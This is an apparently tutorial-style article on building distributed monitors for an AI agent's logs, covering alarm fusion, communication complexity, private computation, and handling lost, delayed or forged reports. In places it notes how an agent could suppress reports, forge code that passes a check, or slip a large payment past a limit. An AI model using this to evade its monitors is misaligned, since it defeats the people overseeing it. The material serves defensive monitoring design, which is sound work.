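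Designers then have to search far more possibilities. A monitor with 20 possible views has 21 possible thresholds, but it can assign one bit to each view in 2^20 ways, or about a million. Two monitors have about a trillion combinations. Tsitsiklis and Athans proved in 1985 that even for two sensors that send one bit each, deciding whether some strategy achieves a given error rate is *NP-complete*. An algorithm that always solves this problem in polynomial time is unlikely to exist, because it would imply that P = NP. This is a worst-case result, so a particular pair of monitors may still be easy to design for.

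### Counting alarms

Larger teams also raise more false alarms if any member can trigger one. Suppose twenty monitors each independently flag 1% of good runs. The chance that none of them flags a given good run is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so *alarm if any* raises a false alarm on about 18% of good runs. To keep the team's false alarm rate at 1%, each monitor could flag only about one good run in 2,000.

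The coordinator could instead wait until several monitors flag the same run. For identical sensors that follow the same rule and send one bit each, Tsitsiklis notes that the number of flags contains everything the coordinator needs, provided that their views are conditionally independent. But the best number to require depends on how many monitors a violation affects:

| Flags required | Good runs flagged | Violations caught if each monitor catches 30% | Violations caught if one monitor catches 90% and the rest see nothing unusual |
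|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2% | 99.9% | 91.7% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 99.2% | 15.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 96.5% | 1.4% |

If a violation leaves weak traces in every log, requiring three flags almost eliminates false alarms and still catches nearly all violations. But the team will rarely catch a violation under this rule if only one log shows it. A company with specialised monitors should therefore be wary of voting. It could let one monitor with strong evidence raise the alarm alone, or have the monitors report graded scores instead of flags.

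Adding a monitor to a team makes *alarm unless cleared* more likely to miss a violation, whereas it makes *alarm if any* more likely to raise a false alarm. If each of twenty monitors wrongly clears 1% of violations, independently of the others, the coordinator misses about 18% of violations, because one clearance is enough to prevent the alarm. With three monitors, as in the running example, it misses about 3%.

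### Adding up scores

A monitor can send the coordinator the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, ln L(v), which measures how strong its evidence is. A positive score is evidence for a violation, a negative score is evidence against one, and a score of 0 means that the view is equally likely with or without a violation.

If the views are conditionally independent, the probability of all the views together is the product of their separate probabilities, in good runs and in bad runs alike. The likelihood ratios therefore multiply and their logarithms add:

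ln L(v_1, ..., v_n) = ln L_1(v_1) + ... + ln L_n(v_n).

The sum contains everything in the full views that bears on whether there was a violation. To turn it into a probability, the coordinator adds the logarithm of the prior odds, which are the odds of a violation before anyone looks at the logs.

Weak evidence can accumulate in this way. Suppose each monitor looks for a sign that appears in 60% of bad runs and 40% of good ones. A monitor that sees the sign sends ln 1.5, about 0.41, and one that does not sends −0.41. If the coordinator raises an alarm when the sum is positive, the results improve quickly with the number of monitors:

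| Monitors | Violations caught | Good runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 20 | 76% | 13% |
| 100 | 97% | 2% |

A positive sum may not justify an alarm when violations are rare. If one run in a thousand is a violation, the prior odds are 1 to 999, and a violation becomes more likely than not only when at least nineteen of twenty monitors see the sign. Eighteen signs multiply the odds by 1.5^16, or about 657, which is not enough, while nineteen multiply them by 1.5^18, or about 1,478.

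The coordinator can also keep a running total while the agent works. Tsitsiklis describes a sequential version in which the fusion centre decides that there is a violation if the likelihood ratio reaches an upper limit, decides that there is none if it reaches a lower limit, and otherwise waits for more reports. Waiting reduces errors but gives the agent more time to do harm, so the limits depend on how much harm a delay could do.

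A monitor that can rule out a violation has q(v) = 0, so its score is minus infinity and outweighs any finite scores from the others. A report of "unknown" also has a score. If every violation includes a customer file read, and a fifth of permitted runs do too, R's "unknown" multiplies the odds of a violation by five.

### When the sum is wrong

Adding scores is correct only under conditional independence, and dependence can make the total too low or too high. In the running example, it is too low. Suppose that file reads, outgoing messages and missing approvals each occur in a fifth of permitted runs. Three reports of "unknown" then multiply the odds of a violation by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. If one run in a thousand is a violation, the coordinator calculates an 11% chance of one, although a violation is certain because no permitted run contains all three. Adding the scores treats the three facts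 as independent, but the rule concerns their combination. In the parity example, the sum provides no information because every monitor's score is always 0.

Correlated errors make the total too high. Suppose twenty copies of one monitor read the same log and all see the sign that favours a violation by 1.5 to 1. The real evidence is 1.5 to 1, but the total comes to 1.5^20, or about 3,325 to 1. If one run in a thousand has a violation, the coordinator would put the chance of a violation at 77%, when the correct figure is about 0.15%.

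Partial correlation also does considerable damage. Suppose n scores have the same average and the same variance σ² within each kind of run, and every pair has correlation c. The variance of their sum is then nσ²(1 + (n − 1)c). Measured by how far apart the average totals for good and bad runs lie, relative to their spread, the team is worth only as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent monitors. With n = 20 and c = 0.3, that is about three. Even an unlimited number of such monitors would never be worth more than 1/c, or about 3.3.

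Correlation between monitors also changes the results of voting. If twenty monitors always flag the same good runs, *alarm if any* raises false alarms on 1% of good runs instead of 18%. Requiring three flags leaves the rate at 1% instead of lowering it to 0.1%. If the monitors also catch the same violations, the team catches no more than one monitor would.

A coordinator can correct for dependence if it has enough labelled runs to estimate how often each *combination* of scores occurs in good and bad runs. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of reports, and twenty one-bit reports have about a million. Violations are usually too rare to estimate how often each combination occurs in bad runs, so in practice the coordinator would have to assume a simpler pattern of dependence. Good runs are easier to collect, and the coordinator can at least use them to learn which monitors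 tend to raise false alarms together.

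## How much the monitors must communicate

A one-bit verdict can leave out important evidence, and a full log may be too long for the coordinator to read. Monitors can also exchange queries and replies about their logs until they have the answer. *Communication complexity*, which Andrew Yao introduced in 1979, measures the minimum number of bits such an exchange requires.

Roughgarden (2015), in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, sets out the standard model. Two parties each hold an input that the other cannot see. Here the parties are monitors and the inputs are their logs. They agree in advance on a *protocol*, which fixes who sends the next bit and how that bit depends on the sender's log and the messages so far. The communication complexity of a question is the smallest number of bits with which some protocol can answer it for every pair of logs. The model does not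 limit computation, so a proof that a question needs many bits applies even to monitors with unlimited computing power.

A question can be cheap even if neither monitor has any evidence about it alone. In the parity example, one monitor can send its bit to the other, who then knows the answer. If each log contained a million bits and the rule concerned the parity of all of them, one bit would still be enough, because the sender could add up its own log first. Other questions about an agent cost far more:

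| Question | Example | Bits with no error allowed | Bits with a small chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the deployed code the reviewed code? | one-megabyte file | 8 million | 40 |
| Did total spending pass a limit? | ten monitors, alarm within 1% of the limit | 140 | no saving here |
| Did any record that the agent read also go out? | a million records | 1 million | about 483,000 |

### Comparing the deployed code with the reviewed code

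Suppose an agent writes a program, people review it, and the agent then deploys it. One monitor has the reviewed file and another has the deployed file, each n bits long. Computer scientists call the problem of checking whether the two files are identical *equality*. The first monitor can send its whole file and the second can reply yes or no, which takes n + 1 bits.

No protocol that is always right can do better. The reason is easiest to see with files of two bits, where the correct answers form a small matrix:

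| Reviewed file | Deployed 00 | Deployed 01 | Deployed 10 | Deployed 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | same | different | different | different |
| 01 | different | same | different | different |
| 10 | different | different | same | different |
| 11 | different | different | different | same |

1. Suppose the pairs (00, 00) and (01, 01) led to exactly the same conversation.
2. The mixed pair (00, 01) would then lead to that conversation too. Each monitor chooses its bits from its own file and the conversation so far, and each has a file that fits this conversation.
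3. The same conversation ends in the same answer, but the right answer for (00, 01) is "different". The four matching pairs therefore need four different conversations.
4. At least one more conversation must end in "different". That makes five, and two bits allow only four, so the monitors need three bits.

For files of n bits there are 2^n matching pairs, and the same argument gives n + 1 bits. The pairs that lead to a given conversation form a *rectangle*, meaning every combination of some set of rows with some set of columns. A protocol that uses few bits has few possible conversations, so it must divide the matrix into a few large rectangles, each with a single answer. This is impossible for equality, because a rectangle with two "same" entries also contains a "different" one.

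The monitors can send far fewer bits if they accept a small chance of error. Suppose they share a random string of n bits. Each monitor adds up its own file's bits in the positions where the random string has a 1 and checks whether the sum is odd or even. The first monitor sends this result as one bit, and the second compares it with its own. Identical files always give the same result. If the files differ in some position, counting that position adds 1 to exactly one of the two sums. Whatever the other random bits are, the results therefore differ for one value of the random bit at that position and agree for the other, so the check catches the difference half the time. Forty independent checks miss a difference with probability less than one in a trillion, however long the files are.

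This guarantee covers files that were fixed before anyone drew the random string. An agent that knew the string in advance could write a different program that passes every check, so the monitors should draw the string after deployment or use a cryptographic hash function, which is designed to make such forgeries infeasible even when the function is public. The check also cannot distinguish a harmless difference, such as a new timestamp, from a hidden back door, so the company has to remove permitted differences before it compares the files.

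### Watching a spending limit

Suppose the agent can spend money through ten channels, each with its own monitor, and may spend at most $100,000 in total. If every monitor sends one bit per dollar, the coordinator always has the exact total, but this can take 100,000 bits. *Algorithms for Distributed Functional Monitoring* (Cormode, Muthukrishnan and Yi, 2008) studies how to raise an alarm when the total is close to the limit, which takes fewer bits.

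The slides *Continuous Distributed Monitoring* (2012) introduce the idea as a countdown. The total cannot reach $100,000 until at least one monitor has seen $10,000, so no monitor needs to send anything before then. When a monitor reaches that amount, the coordinator collects the current totals and sets a smaller amount for each monitor to watch for.

Cormode and colleagues refine this so that the monitors send only single bits. For an alarm within 1% of the limit, the method works as follows:

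1. Each monitor sends a bit for every $5,000 it sees. Ten bits mean that the agent has spent at least $50,000. Each monitor has less than $5,000 unreported, so the total is still below $100,000.
2. The coordinator tells the monitors to halve the amount. Ten more bits, now worth $2,500 each, bring the reported total to $75,000, with less than $25,000 unreported.
3. The halving continues. After seven stages the reported total is about $99,219, and the coordinator raises the alarm.

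In each stage, the monitors send ten bits in total and the coordinator sends at most ten, so the whole process takes at most 140 bits. For k monitors and an alarm within a fraction ε of the limit, the number of bits grows with k · log(1/ε) and does not depend on the number of payments. The analysis assumes that spending arrives one dollar at a time. A single large payment could take the total past the limit before anyone reports it, so to prevent overspending, the company would also have to hold large payments until the coordinator approves them.

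Cormode and colleagues also give a randomised method in which each monitor reports only occasionally, at random. The communication it needs grows with 1/ε² but does not depend on the number of monitors. For a 1% margin, 1/ε² is 10,000, so the method would reduce communication only for a team of well over a thousand monitors.

### Checking whether any record that was read also went out

Now suppose the company has n customer records. Monitor R has a list of the records the agent read, and S has a list of the records that left the company, including those in routine mailings. The company wants to know whether any record is on both lists. This is *set disjointness*, which Roughgarden calls the canonical hard problem of the field.

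If no error is allowed, the monitors need at least n bits. Each possible list for R can be paired with the list for S that contains all the other records. This gives 2^n pairs, and the two lists in each pair have no record in common. If two of these pairs led to the same conversation, both mixed pairs would lead to it too, as with equality. But R's two lists differ, so one contains a record that the other lacks, and in one of the mixed pairs that record is on both lists. The monitors would then give the wrong answer for that mixed pair, so each of the 2^n original pairs needs its own conversation.

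Randomness helped with equality because any difference between two files changes half of all the random sums. A single shared record among a million has no such widespread effect. In terms of rectangles, a short conversation has to cover a large rectangle, and large rectangles cannot avoid pairs of lists that overlap. Yang and Zhang (2023), in *Lifting Theorems Meet Information Complexity*, prove this with an elementary argument. For two monitors, it runs as follows:

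1. If two lists share nothing, each record is on R's list, on S's list or on neither, so there are 3^n such pairs of lists. Take a rectangle in which no pair of lists overlaps.
2. Pick one record and fix where all the others are. The rectangle can contain at most two of the three placements of this record. If it contained both "only on R's list" and "only on S's list", mixing them would put the record on both.
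3. It is therefore possible to delete this record so that the result is again a rectangle without overlaps, and fills a share of the remaining non-overlapping pairs at least 3/2 times as large as before.
4. After n deletions, the share has grown by a factor of at least (3/2)^n. It cannot exceed 1, so it was at most (2/3)^n to begin with.

A protocol that never errs therefore needs at least (3/2)^n possible conversations, or about 0.58n bits. This holds even if the monitors know in advance that the lists share at most one record.

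For protocols that may err, the argument needs a stronger version, in which large rectangles contain a substantial share of overlapping pairs rather than just one. Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger first proved in 1992 that randomised protocols also need at least some fixed fraction of n bits, and Razborov simplified the proof. *Information complexity of the AND function in the two-Party, and multiparty settings* (2017) gives the exact fraction, about 0.4827 for large n as the permitted error shrinks towards zero. For a million records, that is about 483,000 bits.

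#### How typical the worst case is

Razborov's proof uses pairs of lists, each containing a quarter of all records. The two lists share no records three-quarters of the time and exactly one record otherwise. If they were drawn independently at random from a million records, they would share about 62,500, so something must keep the hard lists from overlapping. A filter that nearly always stops the agent from sending what it has read could produce this pattern, and the company would then be looking for the one record that got through.

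When the lists are independent, the required communication falls to the order of √n bits, or about a thousand bits for a million records, ignoring constant factors. *Communication Complexity of Disjointness under Product Distributions* (Hunter, Milojević and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of this upper bound and shows how the required communication increases as the lists become more correlated. One reason for the reduction is that long independent lists almost always overlap unless their contents follow some known pattern, and short lists take few bits to send.

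For an agent with a specific task, the lists are probably short most of the time. A number from one to a million takes 20 bits, so if the agent read 50 records, R can send the whole list in 1,000 bits. S can compare it with its own list, however long that is. Sağlam and Tardos (2013), in *On the communication complexity of sparse set disjointness and exists-equal problems*, describe how to send fewer bits when both lists are short. R can replace each record number with a hash whose length depends on the length of the lists, not on the number of records in the database. With 50 records on each list, 18-bit hashes keep the chance of a false match below 1%. That saves only 100 bits here, but it would save much more if the company identified records by long file names.

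An earlier protocol by Håstad and Wigderson needs only a few bits per listed record. The monitors share a long sequence of random sets of records, each containing about half the database. R announces the position of the first set that includes its whole list. S then drops every record outside that set from its own list, which removes about half of them if the two lists share nothing. They take turns doing this until one list is empty or the lists stop shrinking as expected. If the monitors followed this protocol literally, R would have to search about 2^50 sets to make its first announcement. The model does not count this computation, which a company would have to pay for.

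### More than two monitors

Let monitor A have a list of the records that nobody has approved for release. A record on all three lists is the violation 110 from the running example, now applied to a single record. With k monitors, the question becomes whether any record is on all k lists. How much it costs to answer depends on what each monitor sees and how the monitors talk:

| Each monitor has | Messages go to | Question | Bits needed |
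|---|---|---|---|
| only its own list | everyone | Is one record on every list, if no other record is on more than one? | order of n/k |
| only its own list | one other monitor | Is any record on every list? | order of k · n |
| every list except one | everyone | Is any record on every list? | at most the order of k · ⌈n/2^k⌉ |

Gronemeier (2009), in *Asymptotically Optimal Lower Bounds on the NIH-Multi-Party Information Complexity ...*, proves the lower bound in the first row. The monitors write on a shared board and know in advance that their lists either don't overlap or overlap in exactly one record, which is on every list. The required communication falls as the number of monitors, k, grows, because lists that barely overlap cannot all be long. With ten monitors and a million records, the shortest list has at most about 100,000 records.

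Rosén and Urrutia (2019) prove in *A New Approach to Multi-Party Peer-to-Peer Communication Complexity* that, without that guarantee, monitors that send private messages in pairs must exchange on the order of k · n bits, provided that n is at least on the order of k. For ten monitors and a million records, that is on the order of ten million bits. Up to a constant factor, the monitors can do no better than sending all their lists to one monitor.

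#### What overlapping views save

In the last row of the table, the monitors' views overlap as much as possible without any monitor seeing everything. Researchers call this the *number-on-the-forehead* model, because each player can see every number except the one on their own forehead. Here, the monitors can send a few counts instead of the lists.

Suppose the company divides its three kinds of evidence among three monitors in this way. One sees what went out and what has approval, but not what the agent read. Another sees reads and approvals, and the last sees reads and outgoing records. Suppose also that every approved record went out, which the first of these monitors can confirm. The other two then each send one number:

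- The monitor that cannot see outgoing records counts those that the agent read without approval, say 50.
- The monitor that cannot see approvals counts those that the agent read but that did not go out, say 47.

Every approved record went out, so the 47 records that stayed inside all lack approval. The other three of the 50 unapproved records went out, so they are violations. The monitors have found the exact number of violations among a million records by exchanging two 20-bit numbers and a short confirmation.

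The trick works because one combination of facts, "approved but not sent", never occurs. With enough monitors, there is always some combination that never occurs. Each of 21 monitors sees 20 lists, and a record can be on or off each list, which makes 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible patterns. A million records cannot produce them all. One monitor names a missing pattern, and a chain of at most 20 counts then gives the number of records on all 21 lists. The monitors communicate at most 420 bits in total, with no chance of error.

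This protocol is a version of one by Grolmusz. *Inner Product and Set Disjointness* (Podolskii and Sherstov, 2017) speeds it up with shared randomness and determines the number of bits needed, up to a constant factor, whenever k is at least log n. A fixed number of bits is enough for every n only if the number of monitors grows at least as fast as some fixed power of n.

The saving is much less certain for small teams. *Deterministic Lifting Theorems for One-Way Number-on-Forehead Communication* (2025) proves that three monitors with such overlapping views still need on the order of n bits if each speaks only once, in a fixed order, and no error is allowed. When monitors can converse freely and use randomness, the best lower bound Podolskii and Sherstov could cite for three monitors was on the order of √n bits, far fewer than the best protocol uses. In *Disjointness is hard in the multiparty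 number-on-the-forehead model*, Lee and Shraibman (2007) attribute part of the difficulty of proving such bounds to the large overlap between views. They also point out that anyone who already knows of a record on all the lists can name it in about log n bits (20 bits for a million records), and the monitors can then verify it.

Overlap also reduces confidentiality. In the example with 21 monitors, 20 monitors hold a copy of each list, and each monitor sees almost everything. A company that had separated its logs for confidentiality would largely undo the separation with this arrangement.

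### Rolling summaries

A run may be too long for a monitor to read at once. The monitor may then read one stretch and pass a summary to the next monitor, or to its own next session, which sees only the summary and the new stretch. This *one-way* communication is much weaker than conversation.

Suppose the agent reads records in the first stretch and sends records out in the second. With n records, there are 2^n possible sets the agent could have read, but a summary of n − 1 bits can take only 2^(n−1) values. Two different sets must therefore produce the same summary, and some record is in one set but not the other. If the agent sends out only that record in the second stretch, the next monitor cannot tell whether the agent had read it.

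Using randomness does not make a short summary reliable. Roughgarden proves this for the *index* problem, in which the receiver needs one bit of the sender's data and the sender doesn't know which. Suppose the agent has read a random half of a million records, and then one record, chosen at random, is sent out. With a summary of 100,000 bits, the next monitor will be wrong about whether the agent had read that record at least one time in eight, however the summary is written.

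The limit also applies to a language model that summarises in prose. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 16.6 bits, so a 1,000-token summary carries at most 16,600 bits, enough for a plain list of about 830 record numbers. If the agent read 50 records, the summary will be adequate if the model lists them, but may fail if it reports only that the agent "consulted several customer files".

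The same bound applies to the memory of a program that reads a log once from start to finish, because its memory halfway through is its summary of the first half. Roughgarden shows that a program that reads the log p times still needs at least on the order of n/p bits of memory.

Letting the next monitor ask questions helps far more, because it can send the number of the outgoing record in 20 bits and receive a one-bit answer. A company that keeps the earlier log searchable therefore avoids the problem, provided the later monitor knows what to look up.

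Some statistics can also be estimated from a short summary. To estimate how many different records the agent has read, a monitor can assign every record a random value between 0 and 1 and remember only the smallest. Rereading a record doesn't change the smallest value. With 1,000 different records, the smallest value is about 0.001 on average, so a smallest value near 0.001 suggests about 1,000 records. One such estimate is rough, but combining many gives an accurate one. An exact count requires a lot of communication, because monitors could use it to solve set disjointness. Two lists share a record exactly when the number of different records on them is less than the sum of their lengths.

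Roughgarden describes a similar contrast for repeated access. A monitor with a small memory can find any record that accounts for more than, say, 1% of all reads, but it cannot reliably estimate, even to within 20%, how often the agent read its most-read record. That would require telling whether the record was read once or twice.

### When bits are cheap

A million bits is 125 kilobytes, which a network can carry in a fraction of a second. Even ten million such logs would take up 1.25 terabytes, which fits on a single disk. If both monitors have lists of record numbers, the simplest solution is to send one list to a program that compares them. The lower bounds are then still true but matter little in practice.

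These amounts of data matter more when a person or a language model has to make the comparison. As plain text, 125 kilobytes is about 20,000 words, which takes more than an hour to read. For a language model with the vocabulary above, a million incompressible bits take up at least 60,000 tokens of context. A company may have to process this much data for every run, and most runs will contain no violation.

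Whether a program can do the comparison depends on the rule. A program can match record numbers, but if the agent paraphrases a customer file, the outgoing message contains no number to match and hashes of the two texts will differ, so someone has to read both texts side by side. It is usually better to have simple programs narrow down the candidates first, for instance to the 50 files that the agent opened, so that the reader has to check only those.

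### Revealing only the verdict

Short messages can still disclose a lot. R's list of 50 records shows S exactly which customers the agent dealt with. Hashing the list gives little protection, because S can hash all million record numbers and compare the results. An 18-bit hash matches only about four records, and a longer hash will usually match just one.

*Secure computation* lets the monitors find the answer without disclosing their logs. Rosén and Urrutia cite a classic result that three or more parties who exchange private messages can compute any function without learning anything but its value. The guarantee holds even against a party with unlimited computing power. Two parties cannot do this for every function, but they can often get a similar guarantee by assuming that certain computations are infeasible.

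A sum shows how random numbers can hide the inputs. Suppose R, S and A have seen the agent spend $400, $250 and $300. They work with remainders after division by 10,000:

1. R picks a random number from 0 to 9,999, say 7,120, adds its $400 and sends 7,520 to S.
2. S adds its $250 and sends 7,770 to A.
3. A adds its $300 and sends 8,070 back to R.
4. R subtracts 7,120 and announces the total, $950.

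S and A each receive a number that was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9,999, so neither can infer anything about the others' amounts from it. R learns only the total. But if R and A share the numbers they exchanged with S, they can work out S's amount, which is the difference between the number S received and the number it sent. To reveal only whether the total passed a limit, the monitors would have to hide the total too, for instance by dividing it into pieces as in Shamir's scheme, and carry out the comparison on the pieces, which takes more messages.

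Privacy also requires randomness. Rosén and Urrutia prove that private set disjointness needs at least on the order of n random bits, even though the answer is a single bit. The monitors must still exchange on the order of k · n bits, since the lower bound for peer-to-peer messages also applies to private protocols. Machines can easily generate a million random bits. The greater practical problem may be that a verdict alone leaves an investigator with nowhere to start, so the company needs a procedure for opening the relevant records after an alarm.

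Even a perfectly private protocol reveals whatever can be inferred from its answer. If R's list contains only one record, R learns from the answer whether that record went out. A monitor could reconstruct the other monitor's entire list by submitting one record at a time. The company would therefore have to limit how many queries a monitor can make and check that the lists a monitor submits come from its own log.

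## Missing, late and false reports

So far we have assumed that every report reaches the coordinator and is true. In practice, a server can crash before it forwards its log, an attacker can block a connection, and someone can tamper with a monitor so that it sends a false record. An agent with enough network access might cause any of these failures itself.

Missing reports are hard to interpret because a monitor that has seen nothing may also send nothing. The basic fusion rule *alarm if anyone knows* treats silence as an all-clear, so the team misses a violation if the report of it is lost. The other basic rule, *alarm unless cleared*, treats silence as a reason to raise an alarm, so a lost clearance causes a false alarm.

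### Why the coordinator needs a third verdict

No cleverer rule removes the problem, as Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2027), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, prove. They consider three properties that a company would want its coordinator to have:

- *Sound*: it never reports "no violation" after a violation, or "violation" when there was none.
- *Decisive*: it never reports "unknown".
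- *Available*: it answers by every deadline.

Suppose that establishing a violation takes evidence from at least two monitors, and that an adversary can block or delay reports but not forge them. Then no coordinator has all three properties.

To see why, leave approvals aside and suppose the company forbids any outside message in a run in which the agent reads a customer file. Once both events have occurred, nothing later can undo the violation, which is the kind of rule the theorem covers. Compare two runs:

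| What the agent does | R's report | S's report | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a customer file and sends a message | blocked | arrives | violation |
| Sends a message only | none, because R saw nothing | arrives | no violation |

1. In both runs, the coordinator has S's report and nothing from R.
2. At the deadline, an available and decisive coordinator must report either "violation" or "no violation". It has the same information in both runs, so it gives the same answer.
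3. "No violation" is wrong in one run and "violation" is wrong in the other, so the coordinator is not sound.

The general proof takes a smallest set of events that makes a violation and removes one of them. Having R report "no file read" would not help, because the adversary could delay that report past the deadline. The two runs are indistinguishable to the coordinator once T includes runs in which reports go missing.

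Three assumptions carry the proof, and dropping any of them opens a way out:

- *The evidence is spread over several monitors.* A monitor that saw both file reads and messages could decide on the spot.
- *Reports can take any length of time.* If every report were certain to arrive within ten seconds, silence after ten seconds would show that R had nothing to report.
- *There is a deadline.* A coordinator that only had to be right eventually could wait for late reports.

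If a company can't change any of these, it has to give up one of the three properties, usually decisiveness. The coordinator can report "violation" as soon as it has the evidence, because nobody can have forged that evidence. It should report "no violation" only if it can show that no relevant evidence is missing, and "unknown" otherwise. A coordinator that always reported "unknown" would also be sound and on time, so Kekatos and colleagues add a fourth requirement, that the coordinator reach the correct verdict within a bounded delay when nothing is missing.

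Here "unknown" means that the coordinator cannot tell whether its evidence is complete, not that complete evidence fits both good and bad runs. The error to avoid is what Kekatos and colleagues call a *silent false all-clear*, in which the coordinator reports "no violation" on supposedly complete evidence although a violation has occurred. They consider this worse than a missed detection because people who receive the report take it as assurance that the system is clean.

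### Sequence numbers and beacons

To justify an all-clear, the coordinator has to know that it holds everything the monitors recorded. Two simple devices make this possible.

With *sequence numbers*, each monitor numbers its log entries 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the coordinator has R's entries 1 and 3, then entry 2 exists but hasn't arrived. This check never raises a false suspicion, although the missing entry may still be on its way. It can't detect a lost entry at the end of the log, because no later entry exposes the gap.

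A *beacon* is a short message that each monitor sends at regular intervals, containing its latest sequence number and the time. Suppose R's beacon from 12:05 gives the number 7. If the coordinator holds entries 1 to 7, it has everything that R recorded up to 12:05. If it holds only 1 to 6, entry 7 is missing. If no beacon arrives for some time, the coordinator treats R as unavailable. Since R could merely be slow, a missing beacon justifies reporting "unknown" but not raising an alarm.

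The coordinator can then judge the run up to the latest time that all the monitors have covered. If it has complete records from R up to 12:05, from S up to 12:04 and from A up to 12:01, it can report "no violation up to 12:01". If an attacker silences A, the verdict stays correct for the period it covers but becomes more and more out of date.

Beacons also let the coordinator rely on the absence of an event, as the original running example requires. In run 110, the missing approval is part of the violation. The coordinator cannot safely raise an alarm just because it has received no report of an approval from A, since such a report might have been lost. Once A's beacon confirms that A's log is complete for the relevant period, the coordinator can conclude that nobody approved the message.

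If R sends nothing during some period, the coordinator cannot tell whether R saw a file read, so it cannot soundly report "no violation" for that period. Each monitor whose evidence could matter must therefore send at least one message per period, and one is enough however many events occur. With three monitors and a period of one minute, this comes to 4,320 messages a day. The countdown method for watching a spending limit saved messages by letting monitors stay silent until they had something to report, so a company that fears suppression would have to add beacons to it.

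#### Tests on a drone swarm

Kekatos and colleagues tested these methods on the monitoring system of a simulated swarm of four surveillance drones, whose missions a language model had planned. Checking three rules required evidence from several drones. These rules barred the swarm from assembling a certain combination of intelligence, exceeding a shared limit on emissions, or entering a sensitive zone before authorisation. The missions ran without faults, with one report dropped, or with one drone jammed, and contained nine violations in all.

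Monitors that each watched a single drone gave a silent false all-clear for all nine. A central monitor that judged whatever evidence reached it did so for three. The version with sequence numbers, beacons and an independent clock gave none. The check for gaps and the clock can't replace each other. With the gap check off, the system gave a false all-clear after the dropped report but not under jamming. With the clock off, it gave two under jamming and none after the dropped report.

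They also varied what each drone sent, and scored the verdicts at regular moments during the missions:

| Each drone sends | Bytes per period | Silent false all-clears | "Unknown" | Detects the violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All event reports and a beacon | 364 | 0 of 69 | 26 of 69 | yes |
| Half the event reports and a beacon | 192 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 | never |
| A beacon only | 24 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 | never |
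| All event reports, no beacon | 340 | 25 of 72 | 0 of 72 | yes |
| Nothing | 0 | 36 of 72 | 0 of 72 | never |

Leaving out the beacon saved less than 7% of the data and produced 25 false all-clears. Leaving out event reports made the system useless for detection, but it still gave no false verdicts. The tests were small, and this comparison used a simulated network. The proofs also predict the zeros, so the tests are more informative about overhead and how the other designs fail.

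#### Changes to the monitoring system itself

A monitor may also fall silent because someone has retired it. In another experiment, a drone watching one sector either left the mission or was jammed. When the coordinator treated a silent drone as gone, it gave 24 false all-clears without warning. When it treated the drone as still present, it left open 27 verdicts that the departure had already settled. Recording departures in the same numbered log as other events eliminated both problems. A company should log a monitor's removal in the same way and protect that entry as carefully as the evidence.

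Large systems often have intermediate servers that collect reports and pass them on. If such a server assigns the sequence numbers and is then destroyed, the entries it hasn't forwarded can be lost, along with any sign that they existed. In each of six simulated runs of this kind, the coordinator gave false all-clears, with 22 in a row in the worst configuration. Numbering entries at the source reduced the 22 to seven, and limiting each verdict to the period the beacons covered reduced them to none. To recover the lost entries, the monitors also had to keep their own copies until the coordinator, not just the intermediate server, confirmed receipt.

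### How many monitors must see each event

Beacons show that evidence is missing but cannot replace it. If several monitors see each event, the coordinator can get the missing evidence from another monitor. Copies of a monitor do not help a team distinguish more cases when every report arrives and is true, but they protect the team when reports are missing or false.

Rodríguez, Bonakdarpour and colleagues (2026), in *On the Solvability of Sound Distributed Verification under Byzantine Faults*, work out how much duplication is needed. The *overlap* is the smallest number of monitors that see any given event. Messages can take any length of time, there is no deadline, and up to t monitors may fail. The aim is to rebuild the exact set of events that occurred. In their model the monitors exchange logs and each working monitor rebuilds the set, but the arguments are the same for a reliable coordinator:

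- If the t monitors may crash, the overlap must be at least t + 1.
- If the t monitors may lie, the overlap must be at least 2t + 1.

In both cases that much overlap is also enough. For one faulty monitor, the numbers are two and three.

#### Monitors that crash

Suppose only monitor A sees approvals, and A crashes before it reports. The coordinator then receives the same reports in a run with an approval as in a run without one, so its record will be wrong for one of those runs whether it includes the approval or leaves it out. The same argument applies to any event that at most t monitors see, because all of them may crash.

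With an overlap of t + 1, the coordinator waits for reports from all but t of the monitors. That many reports always arrive eventually. At most t reports are then missing, and t + 1 monitors saw each event, so at least one report that arrived contains it.

#### Monitors that lie

A lying monitor can omit real events and invent others, so an overlap of two is not enough against one liar. Suppose three monitors each see some of the approvals for three customers, Ash, Birch and Cole. In each of the following runs, the company approved messages for two of the customers, and two monitors saw each approval. The liar saw both approvals but reports only an approval for the third customer, which never happened.

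| Real approvals | Liar | Monitor 1 reports | Monitor 2 reports | Monitor 3 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash, Cole | monitor 2 | Ash | Birch | Cole |
| Birch, Cole | monitor 1 | Ash | Birch | Cole |
| Ash, Birch | monitor 3 | Ash | Birch | Cole |

The coordinator receives the same three reports in all three runs. It knows that one approval is false but cannot tell which. Waiting longer does not help, since all the reports have arrived. For larger t, a group of t monitors replaces each monitor in the table. Rodríguez and colleagues add honest bystanders to the example, who also see the same reports in every run and so cannot tell which approval is false either.

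With an overlap of three, at least two honest monitors see each real event, while only the liar reports an invented one. The coordinator can therefore accept an event exactly when at least two monitors report it. Because the liar may never report, the coordinator waits for all but one of the monitors, and keeps waiting only if some event has a single report. In that case the last monitor must be honest, so its report will arrive. If the event is real, the last monitor is another honest one that saw it, and if the event is invented, the liar has already reported.

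The running example has an overlap of one, so a single crash can leave the record incomplete. With three monitors and one possible liar, each monitor would have to see everything, which defeats the purpose of separating the logs. Less duplication is needed if the system where an event occurs signs each log entry, because a dishonest monitor can then leave entries out but cannot invent them. One signed copy is enough to prove an event occurred, so two monitors per event are enough against one liar, provided that every honest report arrives by a known time.

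The thresholds are stated as a number of failed monitors, regardless of why they failed. Five monitors on the same server may all crash together, in which case an overlap of five gives no protection. Rodríguez and colleagues leave such dependent failures for future work.

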